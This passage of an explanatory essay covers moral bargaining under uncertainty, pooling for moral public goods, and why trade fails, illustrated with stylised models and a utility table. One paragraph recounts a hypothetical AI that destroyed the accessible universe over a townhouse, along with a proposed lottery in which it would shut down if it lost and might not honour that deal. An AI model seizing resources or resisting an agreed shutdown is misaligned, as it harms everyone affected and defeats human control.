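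Bargaining also limits fanaticism, because a view's influence depends on the person's credence in it and not on how much would be at stake if it were true. In the stranger's case, the representative of linear value would own 1% of the share and could hand over only that much.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt still tentatively prefer maximising expected choiceworthiness. Suppose someone is torn between two moral theories, one favouring a charity for the poor and the other a charity for animals, and each theory's value is linear in the money its charity gets. Under Nash's formula, splitting the budget is then no better than tossing a suitably weighted coin for all of it. But people who want to split the money usually prefer that to a coin toss, and a principal with a trillion star systems probably would too.

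They also worry that the answer depends on which decisions the person considers together. They imagine Jenny, who must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of extinction. She is evenly divided between a theory on which the donation matters most and one on which not killing matters most. If she bargains over each choice separately, she tosses a coin for each. If she bargains over them together, she doesn't kill anyone and gives the money to reducing extinction risk, a combination both theories rate highly. So an assistant that uses bargaining should consider together as many future offers as it can foresee.

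### Pooling for shared aims

People who want different things for themselves may still share some moral aims. Forethought imagines a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill their galaxy with simulations of themselves, or with something everyone values, such as flourishing civilisations. Each person values their own simulations a thousand times as much as the shared good, and cares nothing for other people's simulations.

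If everyone acts alone, each person fills their galaxy with copies of themselves and gets a value of 1. If they all agree to fund the shared good instead, each gets a million galaxies of something worth a thousandth as much per galaxy, for a total value of 1,000. The idea goes back to the economist Milton Friedman, and Paul Christiano calls such goods moral public goods.

A second model adds basic needs. Ten billion people divide $100 trillion equally, and each has the utility function

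U = √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g,

where x is the person's spending on basic needs, y is their spending on copies of themselves, and g is everyone's total spending on the shared good.

| | Basic needs | Copies of oneself | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person owns everything | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| Equal owners, no agreement | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Equal owners, with an agreement | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

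Under the agreement, each dollar a person gives brings ten billion dollars to the shared good. That adds 0.05 to their utility, twice as much as spending the dollar on copies. With fewer than five billion people, the shared good would get nothing.

Linear preferences make this kind of agreement more valuable, because each additional unit of the shared good is worth as much as the last, but they make most other moral trades less valuable. Suppose two people each own a galaxy, and one cares only about pleasure and the other only about freedom. Even if they filled both galaxies with a society that was nearly perfect by both standards, each would at most double the value they could get alone. Forethought adds that similar values can make a compromise harder. Suppose Annie and Bob both want to fill space with worship, but of different gods, and no act of worship serves both. Either of them could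 probably make a better deal with Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment.

Views that can be satisfied with few resources are much easier to accommodate. This is a reason to bargain early, before people become so rich that their only unmet wants are limitless.

Pooling is less reliable when preferences aren't linear. If private wants level off, spreading wealth among many people who can't make agreements leaves less for the shared good than a single owner would give, because each person satisfies their private wants first. If people spend a fixed fraction of their income on moral aims whatever the price, as many seem to do today, a ten-billion-fold discount won't change how much they spend on those aims. An assistant that has only seen its principal give to charity would have trouble telling whether the principal would join the pool.

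### Where trade fails

In the universe-size trade, a linear owner who turns out to live in the small universe has to hand over everything and gets nothing back, which gives them a strong reason to break the agreement. Forethought expects that superintelligence could make contracts impossible to break. But the owners must sign before they learn the universe's size, so an assistant can't always wait for its principal to finish reflecting.

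Another problem with pooling is that each person would like everyone else to pay. Forethought considers contracts that take effect only if enough people sign. If everyone must sign, one refusal ruins the agreement, but if 90% is enough, people are tempted to leave it to the others. In a model with a thousand people who value the shared good 1% as much as their own, a contract with the 90% threshold takes effect only about a third of the time. With a hundred million people who value it 0.001% as much, the chance is one in 100,000, even though each signer would pay $1 and get $900 worth of value if it took effect.

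People might even alter their own minds to stop caring about the shared good, so that nobody asks them to contribute to it. Forethought therefore favours a government that can tax, with power widely distributed among voters. It also hopes that people might contribute because their choice is evidence of what similar minds elsewhere in the universe will do, but this relies on a disputed theory of decision-making.

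Bargaining can also reward threats. A person who would lose a lot if talks failed has to accept worse terms, so others can gain by making failure worse for that person. In Forethought's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, and she threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless he gives her resources. If she sometimes carries out such threats, the damage could exceed all the gains from trade, especially on views that limit how good things can get but not how bad suffering can be.

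Rivals who don't bargain may fight instead, which is also a gamble. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik 2013) argues that rivals may all do better in expectation by compromising than by fighting until one takes everything. This can be true even for rivals who value resources linearly, if fighting would destroy some of the resources.

A commenter on *All About Concave and Convex Agents* suggested such a compromise for the AI that destroyed the accessible universe over one townhouse. The owner could have offered the AI a lottery with slightly better odds than its plan of attack. If the AI won, it would get the house, and otherwise it would shut down and give back the world. But the commenter pointed out that after the draw, the loser would have little reason to keep the agreement.

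Trade is least useful when everyone would lose together. Suppose an owner with linear value wants to run a physics experiment that has a 10% chance of multiplying everyone's resources by twenty and a 90% chance of destroying everything. A neighbour with one share and a saturation scale of one share already has 63% of the value they could ever get. They would refuse any chance of destruction above 37%, whatever the reward for success, and nothing would be left to compensate them after a failure.

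The neighbour could offer to pay the linear owner not to run the experiment. But the experiment would double the linear owner's expected holdings, so if each of them has one share, the neighbour would have to give up their entire share to stop it. A hundred neighbours could each pay 1% of a share, but then anyone with a dangerous enough experiment could demand the same. A law against such experiments would protect the neighbours without rewarding the people who threaten them.
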